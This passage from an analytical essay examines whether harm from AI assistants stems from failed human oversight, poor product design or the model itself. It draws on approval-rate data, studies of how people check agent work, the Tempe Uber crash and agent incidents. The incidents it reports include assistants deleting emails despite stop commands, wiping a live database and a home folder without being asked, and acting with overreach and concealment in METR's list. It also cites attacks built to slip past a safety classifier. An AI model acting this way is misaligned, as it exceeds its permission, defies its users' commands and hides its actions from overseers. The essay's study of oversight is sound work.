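With the same values for *p* and *d*, reading that message before it went out would have saved Tom 0.3 seconds on average. It would have saved the tenants 144 seconds in total, because they stood to lose 80 hours. The 20-second check is well worth doing if everyone's time counts, but Tom has to do it and the tenants get nearly all the benefit.

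Tom may care about his tenants and count their time too. Liability can give him another reason to count their loss if they have a claim and think it worth pursuing, but they may not, just as Robb's buyer had little to gain from suing over a wasted evening. He also formed his habit on payments, where he would usually bear the loss himself. If messages to tenants arrive in the same kind of prompt, he will probably treat them the same way.

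### Is it fair to call this complacency?

Some researchers think that the word "complacency" explains nothing. In a 2000 paper quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on aviation safety investigations, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that to call behavior complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Nobody can look at everything at once, so even a person who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable machine fails. Missing the failure shows that they were complacent only if we can say how often they should have looked.

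Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They object that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure, that no evidence can refute it, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for. Tom's case illustrates the second objection, because the evidence that he was complacent is the same missed invoice that his complacency is supposed to explain. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than guess at their state of mind.

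The label can also do harm, because someone who decides that Tom was complacent will probably tell him to be more careful, which is unlikely to work, and leave the prompt as it is. Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, later looked in his own field for ironies in Bainbridge's sense, which are solutions that make a problem bigger.

The simulator experiment answers part of this objection. Parasuraman and colleagues changed only how the program behaved and counted how many failures people caught, so their result does not depend on inferring what anyone was thinking. The experiment could also have produced the opposite result. But it shows only that one group caught fewer failures than another, and Moray and Inagaki could reply that the group that caught fewer may have been right to look less often.

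Answering that requires working out how often people should check. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation with several tasks. It assigns costs to different ways of dividing attention, finds the strategy with the lowest cost, and compares it with what participants did in an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a more "expensive" way. This suggests that they were not just following a good strategy, although the conclusion depends on the model's costs. In that simulation, the best strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was. With Tom's prompts, each check is less valuable when the assistant is more reliable, so the standard for checking has to change with reliability.

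The checking rule can supply one. By that standard, Tom is not complacent when he skips checking routine invoices, even if one turns out to be wrong. Skipping the message to his tenants is complacent if their time counts, even though he may have judged his own interests correctly. The forged invoice is harder to judge. If the prompt had shown the new account number, he should have stopped to read it. But it showed only a familiar name and an ordinary amount, and a careful person with 200 such prompts might have approved it too.

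## How well do people check AI assistants in practice?

Most of the evidence about how people check real AI assistants comes from programming, where the makers of coding assistants can count approvals and refusals, and researchers can test whether code works. Errands like Tom's are harder to study, and the evidence about them comes from small experiments.

The largest set of figures concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. These commands can be as harmless as listing files or as serious as deleting a database. For a long time, Claude Code asked by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to approval fatigue.

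### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many of them were clicking by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for it, because the rate depends mostly on how many requests are harmless, and Anthropic acknowledges that most probably are. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.8% of prompts. Someone who rejects 3% of prompts at random would approve 97% and stop only 3% of the dangerous ones.

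Users also rejected 39% of plans, in which the assistant sets out what it intends to do before it starts, so they don't approve everything they see. But a plan gives people more to disagree with. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done in a different order, while she rarely cares how the assistant lists her files. The difference could arise because users read plans more closely, because they find more to object to, or both.

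The 97% also leaves out the prompts that users had arranged never to see. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing permission for some commands, and nearly all of these users had made it broad enough to allow almost anything. Most had allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python. That permission is broader than it sounds, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Robb's permission to message buyers was also broader than it sounded. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off altogether.

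### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

A better test uses a prompt that everyone ought to reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The rest approved it, although approving it did nothing dangerous in the study.

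About 17% of testers refused the command early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Complacency and approval fatigue would both produce this decline. The test can't distinguish between these two causes, or between testers who never read the command and those who read it but missed the danger.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose at random when each command appeared. If testers who read little also worked faster and were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that would explain part of the decline.

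The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. By the checking rule, a prompt isn't worth reading if a mistake would harm nobody, and testers who knew the environment existed only for the study might have reasoned this way. People may check commands more carefully when their own files are affected. But the low stakes can't easily explain why refusals became rarer, because the stakes were just as low at the first prompt as at the fiftieth.

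### People compared with an automatic check

Anthropic put the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate program judges each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how often people and the program caught the same commands:

| | Program blocked it | Program allowed it | Total |
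|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the program stopped by itself. Testers did little to make up for the program's mistakes, refusing about 15% of the commands that it blocked but only about 5% of those that it missed. Apparently, the same things that made a command hard for the program to recognize also made it hard for people.

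Anthropic sells the alternative that did so well, and it published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers. It also doesn't report how often the program blocked harmless commands in the experiment. The 89% is impressive only if that happened rarely, since a program that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic does say that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include at least one block, but that figure counts justified blocks as well as mistaken ones.

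Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the program with artificial attacks designed to get past it. The program missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary errors, so the program may miss a different share in normal use.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database, and as unintended if the user had not explicitly asked for the action.

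This comparison involves real consequences, but it is harder to interpret than the experiment. It covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so neither percentage measures how often harm occurs in ordinary use. An AI model graded the harm and judged what the user had asked for. The two groups may also have been doing different work, because nobody assigned them to a mode at random. For example, programmers might prefer to approve each step themselves when changing a live database. Serious accidents would then be more common in manual sessions even if people checked as well as the program did.

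Someone with technical knowledge could also tell from the text that the planted commands were dangerous. Many errands go wrong without a dangerous command. Buying two tickets to a concert in Maine isn't dangerous, for example, but only Owen knows which Portland he meant. So the experiment is good evidence that a program can beat distracted people at recognizing dangerous commands, but it doesn't show which is better at recognizing unwanted ones.

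Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though people caught so little in the test. Someone who reviews two such changes a week, and knows they are risky, is much more likely to catch a problem than a tester on her fiftieth prompt.

### Checking and still missing the mistake

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people who had time to check an AI assistant's work and usually did. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding assistant, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the assistant's solutions was correct, one had a defect that made a built-in test fail, and one had a silent defect that the test did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

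One task was to add up a customer's charges. The silent defect was that the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, they learned which of their solutions had failed. They were no more likely to check in the second round, but they chose better checks and understood the results better. Few users of an ordinary assistant get a list of the mistakes they missed.

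The following table shows how far participants got in all 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the built-in test alone | 6 |
| Made only a general check, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
| Checked for a specific problem, but not the one that was there | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognize it | 5 |
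| Recognized the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks. Most of the failures came from checks that could not have revealed the defect, such as asking the same assistant to "check the code". Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect.

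The participants rarely realized that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Skill seemed to help, but the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Participants who often delegated work to AI assistants did no better than those who rarely did.

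We can infer little about mistakes in general from the overall success rate of about 39%, because the rate depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed the defect 8% of the time in one task and 75% of the time in the task with the refunds. At least one participant also said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this effect is real, a single success is enough to make people relax again. Tom might discover that he had overpaid the electrician, read the next invoice closely, find it correct, and go back to his old habit.

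However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and participants caught about two in five silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure. The researchers call the result suggestive, which seems about right.

### Do experienced users check less, or differently?

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 report, Anthropic used Claude Code records to study how users' habits change with experience. In about 20% of sessions, new users let the assistant work without asking them to approve each action. Users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder.

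Experienced users interrupted the assistant more often than new users did. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted by the Greek Courier, reports that new users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users around 9%, where a turn is the work that follows one message from the user. This suggests that what looks like less checking among experienced users is a shift from reviewing every step to intervening when something seems wrong.

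That is plausible, but the numbers can be read in other ways. Someone who approves each action can refuse at the prompt and has less need to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Even at 9%, 91 turns out of 100 go uninterrupted, and The Decoder concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The increase in automatic approval is also partly a matter of settings. As the report notes, Claude Code required approval for each action by default, and some people may only have been changing that to suit their preferences. People who have completed 750 sessions are also probably those for whom the assistant works well.

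Neither the planted-command test nor the February figures can show whether experienced users catch more or fewer mistakes overall. The test measured missed mistakes only at permission prompts. The February figures count interruptions but not the mistakes that went by without one, so we can't tell whether users interrupted often enough.

Two other studies suggest that checking does change form. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) interviewed 17 software developers and found that they supervise in at least four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning with the assistant, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers found generated code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Those developers would miss a silent defect of the kind that Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

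In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise an assistant on live websites in one of four ways. The assistant took fewer problematic actions under the strategies based on planning, but those strategies did not help people nearly as much in stopping such an action once it was visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognize that their judgment was needed.

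People seem to move their attention from individual actions to the plan and the finished work. That is sensible when a mistake shows up in the plan or the finished work. Tom would probably reject a plan to email every tenant about a rent increase he hadn't decided on. But a plan to pay this month's invoices would look the same whether or not one was forged, and by the time he reviewed the result, the money would be gone.

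### Shopping and other errands on the web

A few studies have tested people on tasks closer to everyday errands. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three, each with 12 participants. In the first, employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an experimental assistant that works in a web browser, for three errands at once. They could edit its plan, watch it work and take over the browser.

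- **Adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart** ended with a mistake in one of nine completed attempts.
- **Collecting all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site** went wrong in five of ten.
- **Working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes** went wrong in ten of twelve.

The most common problem with the aquarium passes, which occurred six times, was that the assistant could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Reviewing the assistant's log is a weak check if the log contains the same mistake as the work. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it, much as someone might have believed Ash's report that the secret email was gone.

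These failure rates combine the assistant's errors with the participants' failure to correct them, so a better assistant would presumably lower the rates without necessarily making people better at checking. In the third study, participants used a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the assistant's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right.

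In the second study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it looked reasonable. They did worst with a flowchart of the assistant's steps, recognizing 39% of the wrong answers, compared with 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The answers differed between the displays, so differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap.

Websites can also mislead both the assistant and the person watching it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, tested 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as pre-checked boxes, trick questions and hidden terms. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves on imitation shopping, social media and streaming sites, and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser assistant, doing eight others. The study counted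 letting the recording continue as approval and skipping the rest of it as an objection.

For ten of the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising Operator than on their own. They did equally well for four and worse for two. The paper's text reports 14 improvements, which seems to include the ties. The biggest improvement was with pre-checked boxes, which 33% of people handled properly on their own and 80% when supervising. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so one person can change it by nine points.

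Some of this success was due to Operator itself. In an earlier test without supervision, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. For those five, the people watching it avoided the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time, which was still better than people did alone in four of the five cases.

Participants almost always looked carefully when Operator explicitly asked for confirmation. This result is more encouraging than Anthropic's, but the participants had only eight tasks to supervise, not hundreds of prompts during a working day. They also protected themselves by abandoning tasks when Operator did something unexpected, such as not reading all the terms and conditions. Abandoning a task has no real consequences in an experiment, but at home it could mean that the user's groceries don't arrive.

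Participants also noticed less when they were supervising. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone, and several looked only at the product Operator had selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. A shopper who checks only the selected product can confirm that the assistant bought the right brand of trash bag without seeing that the one beside it was bigger.

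### From programmers to everyone else

The web studies involved roughly 100 people in total, about a tenth as many as Anthropic's experiment. None of these studies followed people who let an assistant write to friends, customers or tenants from their own accounts for weeks, so there is no good figure for how many wrong messages such people would catch.

We can't assume the 13.6% from the coding experiment applies to Tom. He might do better, because "Pay $640 to Hartley Plumbing?" is easier to understand than a computer command, and he knows his building better than a paid tester knows a practice project. But programmers can run tests and often restore an earlier version of their work, while Tom can't test a message before he sends it or take it back afterwards. A polite, well-written message with the wrong date gives him no more warning than faulty code that passes its tests. To measure how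 often he would notice, researchers would have to plant such a message among his ordinary ones, preferably in the fourth month.

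## Is this a failure of oversight, of the product or of the AI?

If Tom pays the forged plumbing invoice by tapping a button on his way to the train, just to clear the prompt from his screen, the assistant's log will still show that he approved it. His bank and his accountant will take this to mean that he looked at the bill and thought it was genuine.

Automation complacency leads Tom to skip the check, which opens an accountability gap because nobody considered whether to make this payment. The gap is also harder to see than usual. When an assistant acts under a standing permission, the log at least shows that no person approved that particular action. Here the log shows a name, a time and an approval, so it looks as if someone decided to make the payment. If Tom's wife asks why he paid a stranger, he has no reason to give her.

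The influence can also run the other way. People may check less if they expect that nobody will ever ask them how they checked.

### Do people check more if they have to explain themselves?

Le and Kunz tested this idea in six experiments with 1,370 participants, reported in *When humans stop thinking* (*Journal of Service Management*, 2026). Participants imagined that they worked for a company and reviewed something an AI tool had written. In the first experiment, they checked four social media posts for a clothing store. One post wrongly claimed that the store was open around the clock. Another offered free shipping on every order, when the store offered it only on orders over $50.

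The researchers told one group to verify everything thoroughly, submit it to a manager and justify their decisions. They told the other group that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look at the posts. Participants who felt less accountable for checking scored higher on complacency. The published coefficients imply that each extra point on the complacency scale raised the odds of accepting one of the two wrong posts by about 75% and the other by about 60%. Complacency had no clear effect on whether participants accepted the two correct posts.

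The second experiment found the same pattern among 160 people who worked in retail, and those with more experience were not clearly less complacent. The third compared complacency with overreliance, the belief that the AI knows better. Participants who felt less accountable were more complacent but did not rely more on the AI's expertise. So telling people that AI makes mistakes may not be enough, because they can know this and still not check its work.

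The other three experiments varied the working conditions:

- **Refund requests.** Low accountability went with complacency most clearly when the procedure was complicated and participants also had several urgent tasks.
- **Appointments at a clinic.** Complacent participants were less willing to check the AI's schedule if they believed they were part of a closely connected team. There was no such link among people who believed they worked independently.
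- **Warranty claims.** Complacent participants were more inclined to trust a wrong letter if the company judged them on following its procedure. The link disappeared if it judged them on the result.

The last finding is the most relevant to permission prompts, because tapping "Approve" is also a procedure. Le and Kunz warn that following a procedure can create "an illusion of due diligence", in which people mistake completing the steps for checking.

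In a summary for SERVSIG, a website for service researchers, the two authors call the lack of accountability for monitoring the primary driver of AI complacency. This claim goes further than their evidence. The main analyses seem to use how accountable participants said they felt, not the group they were assigned to. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check carefully, whatever they are told. In the first two experiments, the statistical models also explained only about 6 or 7% of the differences in complacency between participants. The jobs were also imaginary, so mistakes did not affect real customers.

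Feeling less accountable had no significant effect on whether people accepted wrong output once the analysis controlled for complacency. We would expect this if accountability works by keeping people attentive, but the result then depends heavily on how well the complacency score measures attention.

Still, the idea is plausible, and it is bad news for people who use an assistant at home. Tom has no manager who will ask why he approved a payment, so he is always in something like the experiments' low-accountability group. He also usually approves payments while doing something else.

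### The case that oversight failed

*The silent threat of AI complacency* (Wright, 2026) quotes Le and Kunz, who think that the biggest risk of AI is not its mistakes but "that nobody notices". There is a good argument for this view. Every assistant will sometimes be wrong, as every employee is, and people who delegate work know this, but they can influence whether a mistake reaches anyone. When Muse merged two birthday guests into one, it would have made the same mistake whether or not anyone checked, but it was only a near miss because the boy's mother read the list and corrected it.

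The second part of the argument concerns accountability. Only people can properly answer for an act, so a harmful act always raises the question of which people should have been in a position to answer for it. A better model does not change this, because an assistant that always got Robb a good price for his keyboard would still be accepting offers that no person had considered.

As in Dell'Acqua's model, a better machine might make matters worse because people check it less. Suppose an assistant gets one action in 100 wrong and its user catches 95% of the errors. Out of 10,000 actions, five errors get through. If the maker then cuts the error rate to one in 1,000, but the user relaxes and catches only 40% of the errors, six get through.

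This part of the argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes the user was careful to begin with. In Anthropic's test with a planted command, the refusal rate was only about 17% early in a session and 5% after many prompts. At those rates, the same improvement in the assistant would cut missed errors from 83 to about ten. Users who catch few errors have little vigilance to lose, so in their case a more reliable assistant will probably prevent a good deal of harm, even though it leaves the accountability gap open.

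### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented case of failed oversight is a car crash. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

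The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but it could no longer avoid one within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber relied on the human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to take over. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

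The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of vehicle testing.

This statement of causes does not include the system's failure to recognize a pedestrian. The board expected a system under development to fail and concentrated on what Uber had done to make its failures safe. Uber had removed several safeguards. It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, and reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely used the recordings to check on operators. The board's chairman called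 the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the organization, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

So the official finding supports the view that oversight failed, but Vasquez's inattention was only part of that failure. The board described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. A company that puts one person in a car that mostly drives itself should expect that person's attention to drift, and Uber had the means to check whether it did.

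Prosecutors assigned blame differently. KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019) reported that the Yavapai County Attorney's Office, which had taken over the case, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

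This does not contradict the safety board, which does not assign fault or blame. Federal law forbids the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The term "moral crumple zone" fits Vasquez only partly. People understandably apply it to her because she was the person nearest to the accident and took all the criminal blame, but she had more control than the term suggests. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

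Vasquez also differs from Tom in that Uber paid her to watch, while he uses an AI assistant so that he doesn't have to. If the assistant is safe only when he watches it closely, using it safely means giving up most of what he wanted from it.

### The case that the product failed

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that current products wear down the human attention they depend on.

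They first argue that makers and regulators tell people, through guidelines and on-screen messages, to review, audit and double-check an assistant's work, but that the products offer few means of doing so. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and likely to have side effects. The relevant information appears in several places, faster than anyone can read it, and some of it disappears. The user may not be able to find out even simple things, such as why the assistant changed its plan.

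People respond by taking shortcuts, such as approving whatever sounds reasonable. They also do less of the work themselves, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. If Tom no longer reads his invoices, after a year he may not remember what a plumber normally charges.

Mitchell and her coauthors then add a step missing from Bainbridge's account of automated plants, where the machines did not learn from the operators' inattention. Makers often use people's approvals to evaluate and train their models, and a tired user's approval looks the same in the data as a careful user's. If users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries more quickly, training can favor such summaries even if no one at the company wants that, and the next user will then check even less carefully.

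The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiments, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others. The claim that people take shortcuts fits what researchers have found by watching people use assistants. The claim about lost skills rests on broader evidence, including early measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is quite a different task from supervising an assistant. The paper calls the training loop "potential" and doesn't identify a product in which it has occurred.

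One objection is that people will adapt to AI assistants, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a document to judge, while an assistant takes actions that people have to authorize as it works. Adaptation also requires feedback. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues chose better checks after learning which of their solutions had failed, but Tom never gets a list of the errors he missed.

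Another objection is that supervision will become unnecessary once AI systems are well aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want. The paper argues that no such system exists yet and that people's wishes conflict, so an assistant flexible enough to serve many people will sometimes fail some of them. It also argues that training on people's preferences is unlikely to solve the problem, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less skeptical. The point about conflicting wishes seems stronger. Robb wanted a high price and his buyer wanted a low one, so aligning the assistant more closely with Robb's wishes would not have protected the buyer.

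A third objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. The paper partly agrees, but points out that explanations also take attention to read and can be wrong. It recommends that employers add measures such as breaks and rotating shifts. Those measures can't help Tom, who has no employer to organize his checking. For people like him, oversight depends almost entirely on how the product works.

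Some failures are clearly product failures, such as when Instinct bought a bikini with Benning's store credit. She could not have prevented the purchase by being more careful, because the software did not wait for her answer.

### The case that the AI failed

In the narrow sense, an AI failure occurs when the model produces a bad step even though its instructions were adequate and the software around it worked as intended, but in real cases the model is rarely the only cause.

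Shane Mac, the chief executive whose bank balances ended up in his company's Slack, had set up two Grok Bots to keep his personal and work lives separate. He had used a bot without trouble since August, until an employee sent him a screenshot. According to Mint, the screenshot showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project, and his payments for Netflix and car insurance.

When asked for an explanation, the bot replied "That's on me", which sounds like accountability but doesn't commit anyone to anything. Mac later wrote that the assistant had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly" and that the Grok Bot team had told him they had fixed the problem.

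The model confused two chat groups with similar names, a mistake that a clearer instruction from Mac might have prevented. But the mistake was harmful only because a bot with access to his bank accounts could also get information into a work channel. If the software had kept the accounts and the channel separate, as Mac thought it did, the same confusion would have produced an error message. Mac seems to have received no warning prompt, so it is hard to see what he should have checked.

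The second case is more troubling because a person did try to intervene. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was testing OpenClaw when it went out of control, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Yue said publicly that it kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop.

If that is right, complacency does not explain what happened, because Yue noticed the problem and stepped in. Either the model received her command and continued anyway, which would be a failure of the AI, or the software did not deliver the command in time, which would be a failure of the product. Public reports are often not enough to settle such questions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that these reports leave out potentially sensitive information that would help to explain an incident, such as the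 assistant's browsing history and the model's reasoning text.

In other cases, a person's mistake combines with the assistant's. In July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to create sample data for testing on his own computer. The assistant reportedly ran the project's tests and then a cleanup that emptied the table of users in his live database. The cleanup would have been harmless if the project's test settings had not pointed to the live database, but Lemos had not asked for a cleanup.

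A few days earlier, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an assistant running the same model had deleted most of the files in his home folder. The command that deleted them reportedly came from a second AI program whose job was to review the work. OpenAI acknowledged reports of unauthorized deletions and said it was adding safeguards. An automatic reviewer may therefore add risk as well as reduce it, at least if it can delete files itself.

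### What do 44 incidents show?

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the best-known count of such cases, lists 44 in which an AI system acted clearly against the user's intention. METR grades each incident for overreach (how far the system knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five of the 44 involve both.

| Source of the incident | Number |
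|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

These figures are evidence that models can go wrong in ways that are not simple slips, but they are almost no help in estimating how often this happens. METR selected the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions it considered cheating. Most of the other cases come from companies that chose to publish them, so a company that reports more openly will appear more often. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. None of the sources tracks the errands that ordinary people give AI assistants.

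In a larger count, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified nearly 700 incidents in conversations that users had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. These incidents came from real users, but the count has a different weakness, because people are much more likely to post a conversation in which the AI misbehaved than one in which it did as asked.

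In five of the 44 incidents on METR's list, the system took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, so more careful checking by the user might not have helped. But in none of the 44 did the system effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This supports the case for oversight, but usually only a maker or a large organization can provide that kind of monitoring, and Tom is not going to read his assistant's raw logs.

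Catching an incident also doesn't explain it. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data. Without such access, outsiders can see that a model ignored an instruction but can only guess why.

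### Cause, blame and remedy

"It was a failure of oversight, not of the AI" can be a claim about what caused the harm, who is to blame, or where a remedy would work best. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true when the others are false.

Attributing the harm to only one of these failures is nearly always wrong as a claim about causes. When a person misses an assistant's mistake, the harm depends on both the mistake and the miss. Vasquez's phone would not have mattered that night if the system had correctly identified Herzberg in time, and the system's error might only have been recorded in a test log if Vasquez had been watching the road.

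Blame depends on what people controlled and could have foreseen, so it can fall on someone who played a small part in causing the harm, or on nobody. The best remedy is the change that would most reliably prevent similar harm at a reasonable cost, and it may be needed where nobody did anything wrong. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, monitored operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available again. All three changes make sense however much blame Vasquez deserves.

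The table applies the three questions to the main cases. Its answers about blame are judgments based on incomplete evidence, and new records could change them.

| Case | What caused the harm? | Who is to blame? | Where would a remedy work best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tempe crash | The system misjudged a pedestrian, the operator was not watching, and Uber had removed backups | Vasquez and Uber, although only Vasquez faced criminal charges | Uber's safeguards and its supervision of operators |
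| The keyboard sale | A broad permission and an unfounded message | Mostly Meta, if the prompt was unclear; Robb for some carelessness | The product, with a prompt before any deal |
| Mac's bank balances | An ambiguous instruction, a confusion of names and a route from private data to a work channel | Probably the maker more than Mac | The product, by keeping the two bots apart |
| Yue's emails | The assistant continued after stop commands, for unknown reasons | Unclear without the records | A stop control that works whatever the model does |
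| Lemos's database | A wrong address and an unrequested cleanup | Perhaps both whoever set the address and OpenAI | Limits on what the assistant can delete, and a model less prone to unrequested deletions |
| METR's incidents | Models took steps against the user's intention | Varies; makers, if they knew and did too little | Training, and monitoring by the maker |

The product appears most often in the last column, even where the model made the mistake. This is partly because several of these cases involve software with a visible flaw.

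Software limits also have an advantage as a remedy because they work every time, even when the model is wrong or the user isn't paying attention.

### Where "oversight, not the AI" holds

The slogan is most convincing when the mistake was of an expected kind and someone had the authority, information and time to stop it. The Tempe crash largely fits, since an operator who looked up would have seen a person on the road. Tom knew the right day for the plumber, so his message giving his tenants the wrong day also fits, provided that he read it before it went out or easily could have.

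The same is also true of the accountability gap. However good the model becomes, no person will have made the decision, so people can close the gap only by changing how they set up and supervise assistants.

The slogan is wrong when no realistic check by the user would have helped. Benning's purchase went through without her answering, Yue's stop commands reportedly had no effect, and the prompt for Tom's forged invoice left out the new account number. In METR's five most deceptive incidents, even a close look might not have been enough.

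Defenders could reply that oversight includes everything a maker does to help people notice and stop mistakes, so these were failures of oversight too. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes the slogan almost impossible to refute, because some arrangement could have prevented nearly any harm. It also lets a company defend the slogan in the broad sense, which includes its own design, and then use it in the narrow sense to say the customer should have been more careful. Anyone who blames oversight should therefore be able to say which check was missing and who could have made it.

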